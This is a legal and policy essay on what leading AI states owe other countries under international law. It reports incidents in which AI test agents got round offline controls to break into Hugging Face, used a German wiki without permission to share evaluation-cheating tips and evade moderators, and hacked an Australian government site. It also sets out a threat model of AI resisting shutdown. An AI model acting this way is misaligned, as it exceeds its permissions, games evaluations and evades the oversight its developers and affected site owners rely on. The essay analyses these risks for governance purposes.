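# What leading AI states owe other countries while they compete

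## Who leads in AI and how harm reaches other countries

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies build them, nearly all in the United States and China, but people in almost every country use them or depend on computers that these systems can reach. An accident at one of these companies, or a criminal with a copy of its model, can therefore do damage in countries whose governments had no say in how carefully the company worked. Transboundary harm is the legal term for harm in one state caused by an activity under another state's jurisdiction or control. States have long faced the question of what the harmed state may demand of the other, for example over polluted rivers and nuclear plants. AI complicates this question because the US and Chinese governments are competing for the lead, and each can cite the other as its reason for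 not slowing down.

The question involves three parties. The leading state is the one with jurisdiction over the companies developing frontier AI, today chiefly the United States. The rival is another state competing for the lead, currently China. Third countries are all those that run the risks of frontier AI without competing for the lead, including Germany and Canada as well as Kenya and Senegal. If the United States and China endangered only each other, each could answer the other's complaints by pointing out that both were taking the same gamble. Neither can say this to third countries, which may gain a good deal from the technology but did not enter the race and cannot call it off. They also have little say in how anyone builds, tests or governs AI, as Vashistha (2026) complains in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*. For them, China is a second source of the same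 danger, so most of what can be said about American duties also applies to China's.

### Shares of computing capacity

Computing capacity is the usual measure of who leads in AI, because training and running frontier models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. In The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (September 2026), Nicolas Miailhe, who co-founded a diplomacy platform on AI safety, wrote that the United States has roughly 75% of this capacity, China 15% and the European Union about 5%. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter, had printed almost the same figures in February and credited them to the research group Epoch AI and the US Federal Reserve. The American and Chinese figures match a dataset of chip clusters in which Epoch AI found, in May 2025, about three-quarters of the world's computing performance in the United States and 15% in China. They were therefore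 about sixteen months old when Miailhe used them. The Federal Reserve (2026) cautioned that the Chinese data cover only verified systems and are a lower bound.

According to a newer estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, based on customs records and production data, 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. All other countries together got the remaining 18%, as Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026) notes. The American share of new capacity rose from 60% to 63% a year between 2022 and 2024 to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investors' newsletter that restates Epoch's yearly figures.

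China's share of the world's AI computing power depends heavily on which chips are counted. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of it at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. That figure excludes smuggled chips, which make up about a third of China's total in Epoch AI's median estimate. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, and arrives at the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s (an Nvidia chip used as the common unit). That would be about 16% of the world total of 17.1 million in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), though the percentage is rough because the two counts use different methods. The United States is far ahead on any of these counts.

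Computing capacity is a poor guide to the gap between countries' AI models. Mint's *America versus China* cites a gap of only 4.4 months between the best American proprietary models and the best freely downloadable ones, many of which are Chinese. Capacity is a better guide to which countries are unable to compete. Mreža's *Globalna AI računalna središta* summarises an Oxford analysis that found only 33 countries have data centres fit for AI work, and 24 have the kind that can train advanced models.

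### How harm crosses a border

The best-documented route by which AI harm reaches other countries begins in a company's own tests. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks on computers by itself, and developers often test agents in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with little or no internet access. Harm starts when an agent gets out of the sandbox, or when it is allowed online and does things there that its developers ruled out. The harm then travels as ordinary internet traffic, regardless of national borders.

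In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of several models under reduced safeguards when the models got around the controls that kept them offline and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models for developers around the world. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July, Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and only after that told Hugging Face of its part. The damage was modest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, with no evidence of tampering with the public models. Had the agents altered those models, the harm could have spread to anyone who downloaded them, in any country.

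The other incident came earlier, though the public learned of it later. Over roughly two months, OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a nearly dormant German-language programming site, and used it as a message board for tips on cheating in their evaluations, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. The agents had permission to be on the web and had not escaped, according to the researchers who traced them, cited by Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*. Apparently they were supposed to read but not post. The Reuters reporters Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, call the behaviour closer to spam than to hacking. But their list of affected sites includes a link shortener at the University of Toronto and the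 personal pages of two Polish tech workers, and the man who hosts DseWiki lives in Austria. OpenAI had not contacted him. One American company's test left traces in several other countries, and the site's operator spent hours cleaning up.

The wiki's moderators tried to stop the activity, but when they deleted pages in June, one agent posted directions to a backup page. The activity ended abruptly after visitors from addresses tied to OpenAI came to the site, which the researchers took as a sign that the company had found its agents and switched them off. The developer can therefore stop its agents, but only if it is monitoring them. In the Hugging Face case, an internal team at OpenAI had seen agents go online without permission in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand what this meant. The leading state could have required better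 monitoring beforehand, while a third country could have done very little.

Someone might misuse a model to attack a hospital's computers or to get help with a pathogen. If the model runs on the developer's machines, the developer can watch for such requests and cut the user off, wherever the user lives. The developer can't do this once others have the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, whether the company published them or a thief copied them, and nobody can recall the downloaded files. The developer and the state where it works therefore have their last good chance to act before release. After that, the burden falls on defenders in the target country. The economist Kenneth Rogoff, writing in The Korea Times, thinks rogue states and terrorists will eventually try to build biological weapons with open models. This is a forecast, though OpenAI expects open models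 to reach the hacking ability of its July agents soon. Publication of weights is also the route to harm in which China matters most, since Chinese companies have made open release their strategy.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in a way they cannot promptly stop. The July incident was already a short loss of control by that definition, because about eight days passed between the break-in and OpenAI's alarm. A lasting loss would be more serious. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, sets out the usual account of how one could happen. Developers train a system by rewarding behaviour, but the reward doesn't perfectly match what they want, and the system learns a goal that nobody intended. If it is capable enough, it may then resist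 shutdown and gather resources, because both help with almost any goal. The result could be mass death or human extinction. Distance from the laboratory would protect no one. Since this scenario assumes that no one could stop the system late in the process, every safeguard has to come early and in the country where the system is developed.

How likely this is remains in dispute. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI ends humanity within thirty years at 10% to 20%, while Mint objects that much of the alarm assumes systems that do not yet exist. The 2026 incidents do not resolve the disagreement. Agents got around controls and worked together without human direction, but a company ended the episode once it noticed. Such behaviour may become harder to notice, because OpenAI found that the written reasoning of its later model Astra contains substantially less evidence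 of possible misbehaviour.

On the military route, governments themselves act. Gulf News' *Who controls AI rules?* describes the use of AI in surveillance, targeting and military decision-making, while humans still control the launch of nuclear weapons. Abungu and colleagues stress the danger of speed. If an automated system makes an error and another system responds, a chain of attacks can be under way before commanders have understood the first one. Third countries suffer when they are near the fighting or when it takes place on their territory. They also suffer when they receive weapons, because powers that take sides in other countries' wars tend to supply them, as several states are accused of doing with drones in Sudan. Only the governments in command can stop an escalation, and they can agree on limits in advance. In November 2024, the United States and China agreed on one such limit,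 that AI should not make decisions about nuclear weapons.

### Why some countries are more exposed

A site owner in Austria at least had a regulator with authority over OpenAI. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most serious within two. According to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), the European Commission received a report about the wiki and opened an investigation, using powers over AI providers that it has held only since August. The United States had no law requiring OpenAI to disclose such incidents.

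Most countries have nothing comparable to the Commission. As of December 2024, Abungu and colleagues knew of no regulator in the Global South (more than 130 countries, by their count) that had ever investigated the use of AI in its own society. Expertise and money are scarce there, and other needs are more pressing. They also think a good domestic law would achieve little by itself, because users can get around a ban on a foreign model with a virtual private network, and the data centres that run the model may lie outside the country's jurisdiction. The same tools also do more damage where courts are weak and armed conflict recurs, and sometimes the country's own government misuses them to spy on its critics.

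Lack of computing power also makes defence harder. Hugging Face detected and analysed the July intrusion largely with its own AI. Few organisations in poor countries could afford to do that. Brookings' *Is open-access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries?* reports that a single Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, cost 75% of a year's GDP per head in Kenya and 69% in Senegal. Having few networked systems surely protects a country from cyberattacks to a degree, because it gives an agent or a hacker fewer targets. But it doesn't protect the country against a pathogen or a lasting loss of control, and the systems it does have are harder to replace.

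Abungu and colleagues also count lost export jobs and the spread of Western cultural norms as harms. AI that works as its makers intend can cause both, and they are issues of trade and fairness more than of safety.

### The company's duties and the state's

After the July break-in, public discussion turned first to OpenAI's liability. In The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil points out that the company would have been liable if a human employee had hacked Hugging Face. The law is unsettled when an AI agent does it. Other scholars in the article think a criminal case is unlikely, because a prosecutor would have to show at least recklessness, and that a civil negligence claim is more promising. Negligence claims will also get easier, because nobody can now call such an escape unforeseeable. The same month, Anthropic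 disclosed that three of its models had broken into three websites during tests.

A state's responsibility is separate from what a company owes its victims under domestic law. A company may take every reasonable care while its government fails to set rules for the rest of the industry, or it may break rules that are sound. Governments also differ in how directly they contribute to the danger. One may only let companies operate, while another may license them, fund their work, or push them to go faster. In the United States, neither the government nor the industry can plausibly say that it only followed the other's lead. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that President Trump has opposed calls to slow down on the ground that "whoever wins AI wins". He did so after the heads of several leading companies had asked for a slower pace, though only one that would keep them ahead of China.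 Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology firms, for their part, used the Chinese threat for years to argue against regulation.

A state therefore has three duties to foreigners, which people often confuse. The duty not to cause harm covers the state's own actions, such as its military's use of AI. The duty to prevent others from causing harm covers how the state handles private actors within its reach. The wiki case falls under this second duty because no American official was involved, but American law could have required closer monitoring and a prompt warning to the host. The legal standard for this duty is due diligence, which roughly means using all reasonably available means. The duty to help applies even when the state and its companies did nothing wrong. If criminals attack a Kenyan hospital with a Chinese model, China has the duty to prevent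 the harm, and Kenya can ask the United States only for assistance.

Many moral philosophers consider the duty not to cause harm the strictest and the duty to help the most flexible, though a consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, would see no difference in principle. It therefore matters a great deal which duty applies to a case, and racing makes that hard to decide. A government that fails to regulate a company appears to have failed to prevent harm, but if it also funded the work and told the company to hurry, it may have helped cause the harm.

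Anyone judging a state's conduct, whether as a court or as a citizen, needs to take the questions in order, since the later ones depend on the earlier:

1. Who is exposed, by which route, and who was in a position to stop the harm?
2. What does international law require of the state where the risky activity takes place?
3. How much risk may that state impose on people abroad? No safeguard brings it to zero.
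4. Do those people count for as much as the state's own citizens?
5. How much does racing add to the risk, compared with careful development?
6. Does the rival's conduct excuse weaker safety? An excuse presupposes a duty, so this cannot come first.
7. Which safeguards can the state afford without giving up what it legitimately wants from the lead?
8. Whom must it consult beforehand, and whom must it warn and compensate when something goes wrong?

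## What international law requires of the state where AI is built

No treaty sets the standard of care that the United States or China must impose on companies developing frontier AI. The Council of Europe, a European human rights organisation, adopted the first binding treaty on AI in May 2024, but *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) points out that it leaves out the risk that AI could end humanity. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) calls for urgent legal work between states after the companies' own leaders warned of the dangers. For now, other countries have to rely on customary international law, the rules that states follow because they believe the law obliges them to. These rules generally bind every state, whether or not it has signed a treaty. The most important here is the no-harm rule, the duty of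 states to prevent significant transboundary harm. The rule developed from disputes over a smelter's fumes and a minefield, and applying it to software takes some argument.

### From a smelter to the climate

Fumes from a privately run smelter in Trail, Canada, damaged farms and forests in the US state of Washington. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal decided that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes such injury in another state, when the case is of serious consequence and there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. The tribunal held that Canada had to make sure the company's conduct complied with this rule. With AI, the evidence condition may be the harder one to meet. Fumes from a smelter are fairly easy to trace, but a hospital whose computers fail after an attack would have to show which model the attackers used and how much it helped them.

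The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, greatly broadened the idea in the Corfu Channel case of 1949. British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, killing dozens of sailors. Nobody proved who laid the mines, but the court held Albania responsible because it must have known of the minefield and had not warned the ships. The court said every state is obliged "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights. A state now also answers for what it should have known, so governments mostly can't avoid responsibility by choosing not to look.

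In its 1996 advisory opinion on the legality of the threat or use of nuclear weapons, the court confirmed that all states have a general obligation to ensure that activities under their jurisdiction and control respect the environment of other states and of areas beyond national control, such as the high seas. The Trail Smelter principle therefore bound every state, not just the two neighbours who had agreed to arbitrate.

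The Pulp Mills case of 2010 added a standard of conduct. Argentina had sued Uruguay for authorising a pulp mill on the river between them. The court said that a state must use all the means at its disposal to keep activities on its territory from significantly damaging another state's environment. The state must have good rules, enforce them vigilantly and keep control of the operators. The court found that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties under a treaty between the two countries by authorising the work without first informing Argentina, but that Argentina had not proved its pollution claim.

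In a July 2025 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice applied the duty to climate change. It rejected some governments' argument that the duty covers only direct harm from one country to another, not a cumulative, global process, and called the standard of due diligence for protecting the climate "stringent". Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*, a law firm's summary, says the opinion was unanimous and treats the duty as owed to the international community as a whole. This should make it easier for a state that has suffered no special injury to complain. Simmons & Simmons' *The ICJ's Climate Change Advisory Opinion* (2025) adds that the opinion does not bind states but is authoritative guidance on the law that does.

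Much of the reasoning also applies to AI. The court stressed that due diligence matters particularly where private companies carry out the activity, and that the standard rises with both the probability and the seriousness of the possible harm. But it called the standard "stringent" because science had put the risk to the climate beyond dispute, which is not true of the risk of a lasting loss of control over AI. The American government could therefore argue that it owes only ordinary diligence, and a third country would have to reply that harm on this scale calls for great care even when experts disagree about the odds. The third country would have an easier case about AI agents that break into other people's computers, because this has already happened several times.

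Another difficulty is that the court has discussed the duty since 1996 mainly in relation to the environment, which does not include a hospital's computer system. Corfu Channel supports a broader reading, because it concerned ships and sailors and the court still cited it in 2025 as one of the foundations of the duty.

### How much care due diligence demands

Due diligence requires a state to employ all means reasonably available to it, as the court put it in a 2007 judgment on genocide, but not to guarantee the result. More capable states owe more. In 2025 the court said that due diligence involves taking measures that account for science and international standards, assessing risks and, where appropriate, notifying and consulting other states.

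One of the oldest precedents concerns private manufacturers. Britain was neutral in the American Civil War, but British shipyards built warships for the Confederacy, including the *Alabama*. The United States demanded compensation, and the dispute went to arbitration in Geneva. The Americans argued that a state's diligence must be proportionate to the magnitude of the matter and to the state's own strength. Britain answered that it owed only the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The tribunal's 1872 award leaned towards the American definition and criticised Britain for overlooking a neutral state's obligation to amend insufficient laws. A government that claims today to have no legal power over its AI companies is repeating the British argument that the United States defeated.

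The International Law Commission (2001), a body of legal experts that drafts and codifies rules for the UN, discussed the *Alabama* case when it described due diligence as the care expected of a good government. The commission expects more care from states with developed economies and strong institutions, and more for ultra-hazardous activities than for ordinary ones. What counts as reasonable care also changes over time, so states must keep up with science and technology. This is demanding for AI, because rules written for chatbots may do little about agents a year or two later. The commission also places the heavier burden of proof on the state of origin, meaning the state under whose jurisdiction or control the risky activity takes place. That seems fair when most of the evidence is in company logs that foreign governments cannot read.

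Governments have occasionally admitted that they fell short. In 1986, a fire at a chemical warehouse run by the Swiss company Sandoz sent poison down the Rhine into Germany. According to the commission, the Swiss government acknowledged responsibility for not regulating its pharmaceutical industry adequately.

### The 2001 articles on prevention

The International Law Commission set out the duty in nineteen articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities. The General Assembly "took note" of the articles, according to a United Nations introduction to the text, but states have never turned them into a treaty. They therefore bind a state only where they restate customary law. The general duty to prevent harm is part of customary law, but some of the detailed procedures probably go beyond it.

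Article 1 limits the scope to activities that risk significant transboundary harm "through their physical consequences". Software may not qualify. The commission explained that it wanted to exclude harm from monetary, socio-economic and similar policies, and that the harm must follow from the physical nature of the activity, without a policy decision in between. In its example of a weapons stockpile, the articles cover the risk that the weapons explode by accident, but not the risk that a government decides to use them.

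Code is arguably hazardous in the way that explosives are, even though it does harm only through other machines, because those machines are physical. If an escaped agent shuts down a power station, no human decision comes between the escape and the blackout, so the event looks much more like an explosion at the depot than like monetary policy. The commission also declined to list the activities covered, partly because fast-evolving technology would soon make a list out of date. Article 1 is probably best read as covering physical damage by a runaway system but not the mere theft of data, which would exclude most of what OpenAI's agents did in 2026. It clearly does not cover lost export jobs. Misuse is harder to place, because a terrorist who makes a pathogen with a model's help resembles the government that fires its weapons, but a crime is hardly a "policy decision".

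Even under a narrow reading, the state of origin would still have some duties. Article 18 preserves its other duties under customary international law, and the rule in Corfu Channel does not require physical consequences.

Article 2 defines risk by the combined effect of probability and magnitude. It covers a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm, which the commission considered typical of ultra-hazardous activities. "Significant" harm must be measurable and more than detectable, but it need not be serious. The posts that OpenAI's agents left on the German wiki took up some hours of its operator's time, which was detectable harm but hardly more. A one-in-a-thousand chance that AI kills a million people abroad would surely qualify. The articles set no numerical threshold.

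The test for risk is objective and depends on what a properly informed observer knew or should have known, so a developer's honest optimism is no defence. An activity can also become risky after it has begun. The commission gives the example of a safe reservoir that becomes dangerous after an earthquake. The escapes of 2026 arguably made testing AI agents a risky activity in the same way.

The central duty is in Article 3, which requires the state of origin to take all appropriate measures to prevent significant transboundary harm, or at least to minimise the risk. The state is not responsible for consequences that nobody could foresee, but it must keep looking for dangerous activities on its territory. Where private companies carry out these activities, the state must create and apply a regulatory framework, but it need not involve itself in their operations.

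**Article 6** makes prior authorisation part of that framework. A company needs the state's permission for any new or existing activity within the scope of the articles, and for major changes to it. The state must be ready to withdraw that permission. The commission counts the large-scale use of new technology in an existing activity as a major change. Giving a tested AI model unsupervised access to the internet might also count.

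Article 7 requires the state to base its decision on an assessment of possible harm abroad. Companies can do the assessment themselves, as they usually do in other industries, but the commission presumes that the state names an authority to evaluate the result and accepts responsibility for that authority's conclusions. A developer's safety report would therefore not be enough by itself, however thorough, nor would an official test that looked only at dangers to the developer's own country.

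Two American attempts to set safety rules for AI developers failed. Druzin and colleagues note that President Trump revoked the Biden administration's 2023 order on standards for AI. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers, before training a large model, to make sure they could shut it down promptly and fully.

### Whether the race counts in the balance of interests

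The articles do not make safety absolute. States that negotiate over preventive measures must seek an equitable balance of interests, and Article 10, reprinted in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), lists six factors to consider:

- the degree of risk, and the means available to prevent, reduce or repair the harm;
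- the social, economic and technical advantages of the activity for the state of origin, in relation to the potential harm to the other state;
- the risk to the environment, and the means of protecting or restoring it;
- how far each side is prepared to contribute to the costs of prevention;
- whether the activity remains economically viable with those costs, and whether another place, method or activity would serve instead;
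- the standards that the affected state applies to comparable activities, and those in regional or international practice.

The income and inventions that come with leading in AI clearly count, because they are economic and technical advantages. Military and diplomatic advantages are not listed, but states must consider "all relevant factors", so the United States could argue that its lead over China is one of them.

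The United States would probably gain less from this argument than it hoped. The states are balancing particular safeguards, so the United States can count only the part of its lead that a safeguard would take away. If closer monitoring delays a company by two weeks, that means the value of two weeks, not the value of staying ahead of China for good. The factor on comparable standards is less predictable, because a European government could point to the EU's stricter rules and the United States could point to lax practice in China. Article 10 helps to decide which measures are fair, but it does not remove the duty to take some. A government that says its rival left it no choice would have to plead necessity, a separate and much narrower excuse.

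Third countries have no veto under the articles, and they would also struggle to enforce them. Sulyok (2025), in *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?*, examines the same duty as it applies to solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. Sulyok argues that a state can breach the duty by creating a foreseeable risk of harm, but no court has yet found a breach where no harm had occurred. A country that complained about careless AI development before it caused harm would be asking for the first such judgment. It would also need a court that could hear the case, and the International Court of Justice can do so only if both states accept its jurisdiction. Neither the United States nor China has given a general acceptance.

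### Why a company's act is rarely the state's

A state is responsible for an act only if the act is attributable to it, meaning it counts as the state's own, and breaches one of the state's international obligations (Verfassungsblog, 2024). According to Mondaq's *Cyber Operations, Artificial Intelligence And The Law Of State Responsibility*, the acts of state organs, such as an army or a ministry, and of bodies that exercise governmental authority are attributable to the state. The acts of private actors are attributable only in certain circumstances, when they act on the state's behalf, so a company's tests of its own product for its own reasons are not.

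Government support, even when generous, seldom makes a private company's conduct attributable to the state. In the 1980s the United States armed, trained and financed the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1986 that this support was unlawful, but it did not attribute the rebels' own abuses to the United States because it found no effective American control over the operations in which they took place. By the same test, a company's accidents are not attributable to a government merely because it subsidises the company's data centres and urges it to beat China. If an intelligence agency directed the company to break into a foreign network, the break-in would be attributable to the state. If the army ran the model, the model's actions would be too, because an army acts for the state even when no officer chose the particular act.

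A state can breach its duty of due diligence even when the harmful act is not attributed to it, because the duty concerns what the government itself did or failed to do. The clearest example is the International Court of Justice's 2007 genocide judgment. Bosnia had accused Serbia of genocide, including the massacre at Srebrenica. The court did not attribute the killings to Serbia, but it held that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent them, since it had influence over the killers and did not use it. Similarly, although a break-in by OpenAI's agents is not an act of the United States, a failure by Congress and the regulators to require proper monitoring is. Subsidies and encouragement matter here as evidence of how much influence the government had and how much it knew.

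### Unintended breaches and the dispute over cyberspace

A government's own AI could also harm another state without anyone intending it. In *Two nodes of interaction* (2026), a post on EJIL:Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, Tsvetelina van Benthem considers a model that a state uses to defend itself. Without its deployers' knowledge, the model mounts an operation that interferes with another state's sovereignty. Attributing the operation to the state should be fairly simple, since a state organ deployed the model. Van Benthem asks whether breaching the obligation to respect sovereignty requires intent or some other mental element.

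Van Benthem starts from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert guide to the law of cyber operations, under which a state can violate another's sovereignty by infringing its territorial integrity or by interfering with or usurping its inherently governmental functions. If either violation required intent, governments would have a reason to deploy systems they cannot predict. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) describes a trend away from intent and towards objective criteria such as effects, causation and foreseeability. The harm must be one that would not have happened without the state's conduct, and the link between them must be direct and foreseeable enough to justify holding the state responsible. On this approach, the state in van Benthem's example would be responsible if it could have foreseen that its model might overstep.

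Her post also discusses AI as something sovereignty protects. Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024, and she thinks such designations may affect how the obligation applies. If a ministry can't work without its AI systems, an intrusion into them comes closer to interfering with government.

In one incident she lists, an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website without instructions or authorisation. Australia could hardly accuse the United States of violating its sovereignty, because OpenAI is a private company. It would have to argue that the United States failed to exercise due diligence, and states disagree about whether that duty binds them in cyberspace.

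States also disagree about sovereignty. Britain, for example, denies that sovereignty is a separate binding rule online. Kurosaki (2026) argues in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* that such positions reflect a trade-off. A binding rule protects a state from foreign intrusions, while rejecting or limiting it leaves the state freer to conduct its own operations abroad. Similar motives may well shape the dispute over due diligence. In 2021 the United States told a group of UN experts that it had not found the state practice and legal conviction needed to make due diligence a general obligation. Britain and Israel are also sceptical, while France, Germany and Japan consider the duty binding. China insists on sovereignty in cyberspace, which would seem to imply a duty to control harmful activity on its own territory, but its official statements have been less clear on whether due diligence is a legal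 obligation. The United States and China have both accepted a voluntary UN norm that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for wrongful acts by computer.

The American position is hard to reconcile with *Corfu Channel*, and harder still with what the United States argued in the *Alabama* case. A general rule about activities on a state's territory should not need new practice for every new technology, and in 2025 the International Court of Justice refused to exempt climate change on similar grounds. But customary law depends on what states accept. As long as the most important state of origin denies that the duty applies online, third countries cannot count on it there. They are in a stronger position when the harm is physical, such as the spread of a pathogen, because the American objection concerns cyber operations.

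### Whether states must guard against extinction

Druzin and colleagues make a bolder claim than any court has. They think that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. Scientists disagree about whether this threat exists at all, and most experts who warn of it do not call it probable, so the argument has to work under deep uncertainty:

1. AI might end humanity, and nobody can reliably estimate the probability or rule it out.
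2. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures when delay could lead to irreversible harm.
3. The principle comes from environmental law, but it has become a general principle of international law and now covers any threat to humanity's existence.
4. The human right to life obliges states to protect lives actively, and not only to refrain from taking them.
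5. States must therefore regulate AI so as to reduce the risk of extinction, without waiting for proof.

States also have a reason to act quickly. People can usually learn from the first accident with a new technology, but they might not get another chance if they lost control of a hostile system far more intelligent than themselves.

Opponents think the precautionary principle would justify too much. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained that the California bill would have forced developers into "speculative fiction" about machines running amok. A more general objection is that precaution can paralyse governments, because regulation also carries risks. A ban on frontier AI, for example, might delay a medicine that would have saved millions of people. This objection works against extreme versions of the principle, but less well against the most widely cited version,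 in the Rio Declaration, which states adopted at the 1992 UN conference on environment and development. The declaration calls for "cost-effective measures", and under it states should act according to their capabilities. It supports monitoring and tested shutdown procedures much better than a ban, and it would require the most of the United States and China.

The third step is weaker because the International Court of Justice, in its 2025 opinion, treated precaution as a guiding principle for interpreting and applying other rules rather than as a rule that directly binds states. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the exact legal scope of precaution is disputed. On the court's view, precaution cannot create a duty to regulate AI, but it can make an existing duty more demanding.

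That may be all the argument needs. The court treats precautionary measures as part of due diligence where they are necessary. The International Law Commission also says that prevention can involve acting against serious or irreversible damage before the science is certain. Article 2 covers even a low probability of disaster, so the no-harm rule leads to almost the same conclusion without the disputed step. The rule is difficult to apply to software, but extinction would certainly be a physical consequence.

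The fourth step raises the question of whose lives a state must protect. The main UN treaty here is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which requires each party to ensure the rights it lists for individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The United States takes this to exclude people abroad. China signed the covenant but has not ratified it. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors compliance, said in 2018 that the right to life also protects people abroad if a state's activities affect it in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way. Regional courts have reached different conclusions. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights accepted in 2017 that victims of cross-border environmental damage can fall under the jurisdiction of the state where the damage began, but in 2024 the European Court of Human Rights refused to let young people in Portugal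 bring a climate case against 32 other countries.

This dispute matters less for extinction than for smaller disasters that fall mainly on other countries. The United States owes its own population protection on any reading, and whatever protects Americans from extinction protects everyone else. But after an attack on Kenyan hospitals, for example, the right to life would support a claim only if the broader reading is correct, so the no-harm rule is the safer basis.

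### What a diligent state would have in place

A state cannot supervise a company if it cannot see what the company's systems are doing. EJIL:Talk!'s *Two(ish) Weeks in Review* (2026) summarises Cedric Pfeiler's argument about crewless ships. The state where a ship is registered must monitor it, but the ship's operating data may be on servers in another country whose laws forbid their transfer. A private contract cannot override those laws, so the state needs an agreement with the other government. The United States would face the same problem if an American AI company kept its agents' logs in a foreign data centre.

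The table applies the articles and cases to frontier AI. States may choose their own means, so a single missing item does not prove a breach, but a government that lacks most of the items would find it hard to show that it had used all means reasonably available.

| What a diligent state has | Legal basis | Signs that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| An office that knows who is developing frontier AI and how it could harm people abroad | Article 3 | Officials learn of dangerous tests from the press or a company's blog |
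| A requirement of prior permission for the riskiest work, including major changes and existing projects | Article 6 | The company alone decides when to train, connect or release a model |
| Risk assessments that include other countries, with an official body to evaluate them | Article 7 | Companies grade their own work, or tests cover only domestic dangers |
| Inspectors who can read the relevant logs, including those on foreign servers | Article 5, Pulp Mills | Investigators depend on what the company chooses to disclose |
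| The power to stop an activity, and a record of using it | Article 6, Pulp Mills | Violations have no consequences, or officials waive rules to keep up with a rival |
| Laws that keep pace with the technology | Article 3, *Alabama* | The government says it lacks legal powers and does not ask for any |
| Precautions against unlikely disasters | Article 2, the 2025 climate opinion | Officials demand proof of a catastrophe before they act |
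| Arrangements to consult other governments beforehand and warn them in an emergency | Articles 8, 9 and 17 | Victims abroad have to find out for themselves who harmed them |

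## How much risk a state may impose on people abroad

The law on prevention sets no figure for the risk a state may let its companies impose on people in other countries. Governments have taken such risks before. During the Manhattan Project, some physicists wondered whether the first nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. A report by three of them, dated 1946, found ignition very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable". The test had gone ahead in July 1945. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) compares this with OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI wrote at the time that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, and that these risks needed more research.

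Risk imposition means exposing others to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. Philosophers disagree about when it is acceptable, and *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (van de Poel, 2025) lists nine competing standards. To compare the main ones, suppose the United States permits a company to release a useful AI model that has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone on Earth.

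### Expected harm

Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. If releasing a model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected harm is 8,000 deaths, which Häggström considers a great many for a single product. Under the traditional standard in risk analysis, the release is still acceptable if its expected benefits are larger than its expected harm. American agencies value a prevented death at more than $10 million when they assess regulations, so 8,000 deaths come to more than $80 billion. A model that greatly speeds up medical research could well be worth more than that to the world.

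A stricter version also requires that no other way of reaching the same ends has a higher expected value. If the model would save 12,000 lives a year, releasing it is better than never releasing it. But if another month of testing would halve the risk, waiting would prevent 4,000 expected deaths and only 1,000 lives would be lost to the delay, so the government should wait.

Judging risks only by expected harm leaves no room for extra caution about large disasters. Sven Ove Hansson's entry on risk in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a 1-in-1,000 chance that one person dies with a 1-in-100,000 chance that fifty people die. The second risk has half the expected deaths, so anyone who counts only expected deaths must prefer it. They must also prefer exposing one person to a 90% risk of death over exposing a hundred people to a 1% risk each, although many would find it fairer to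 spread the danger.

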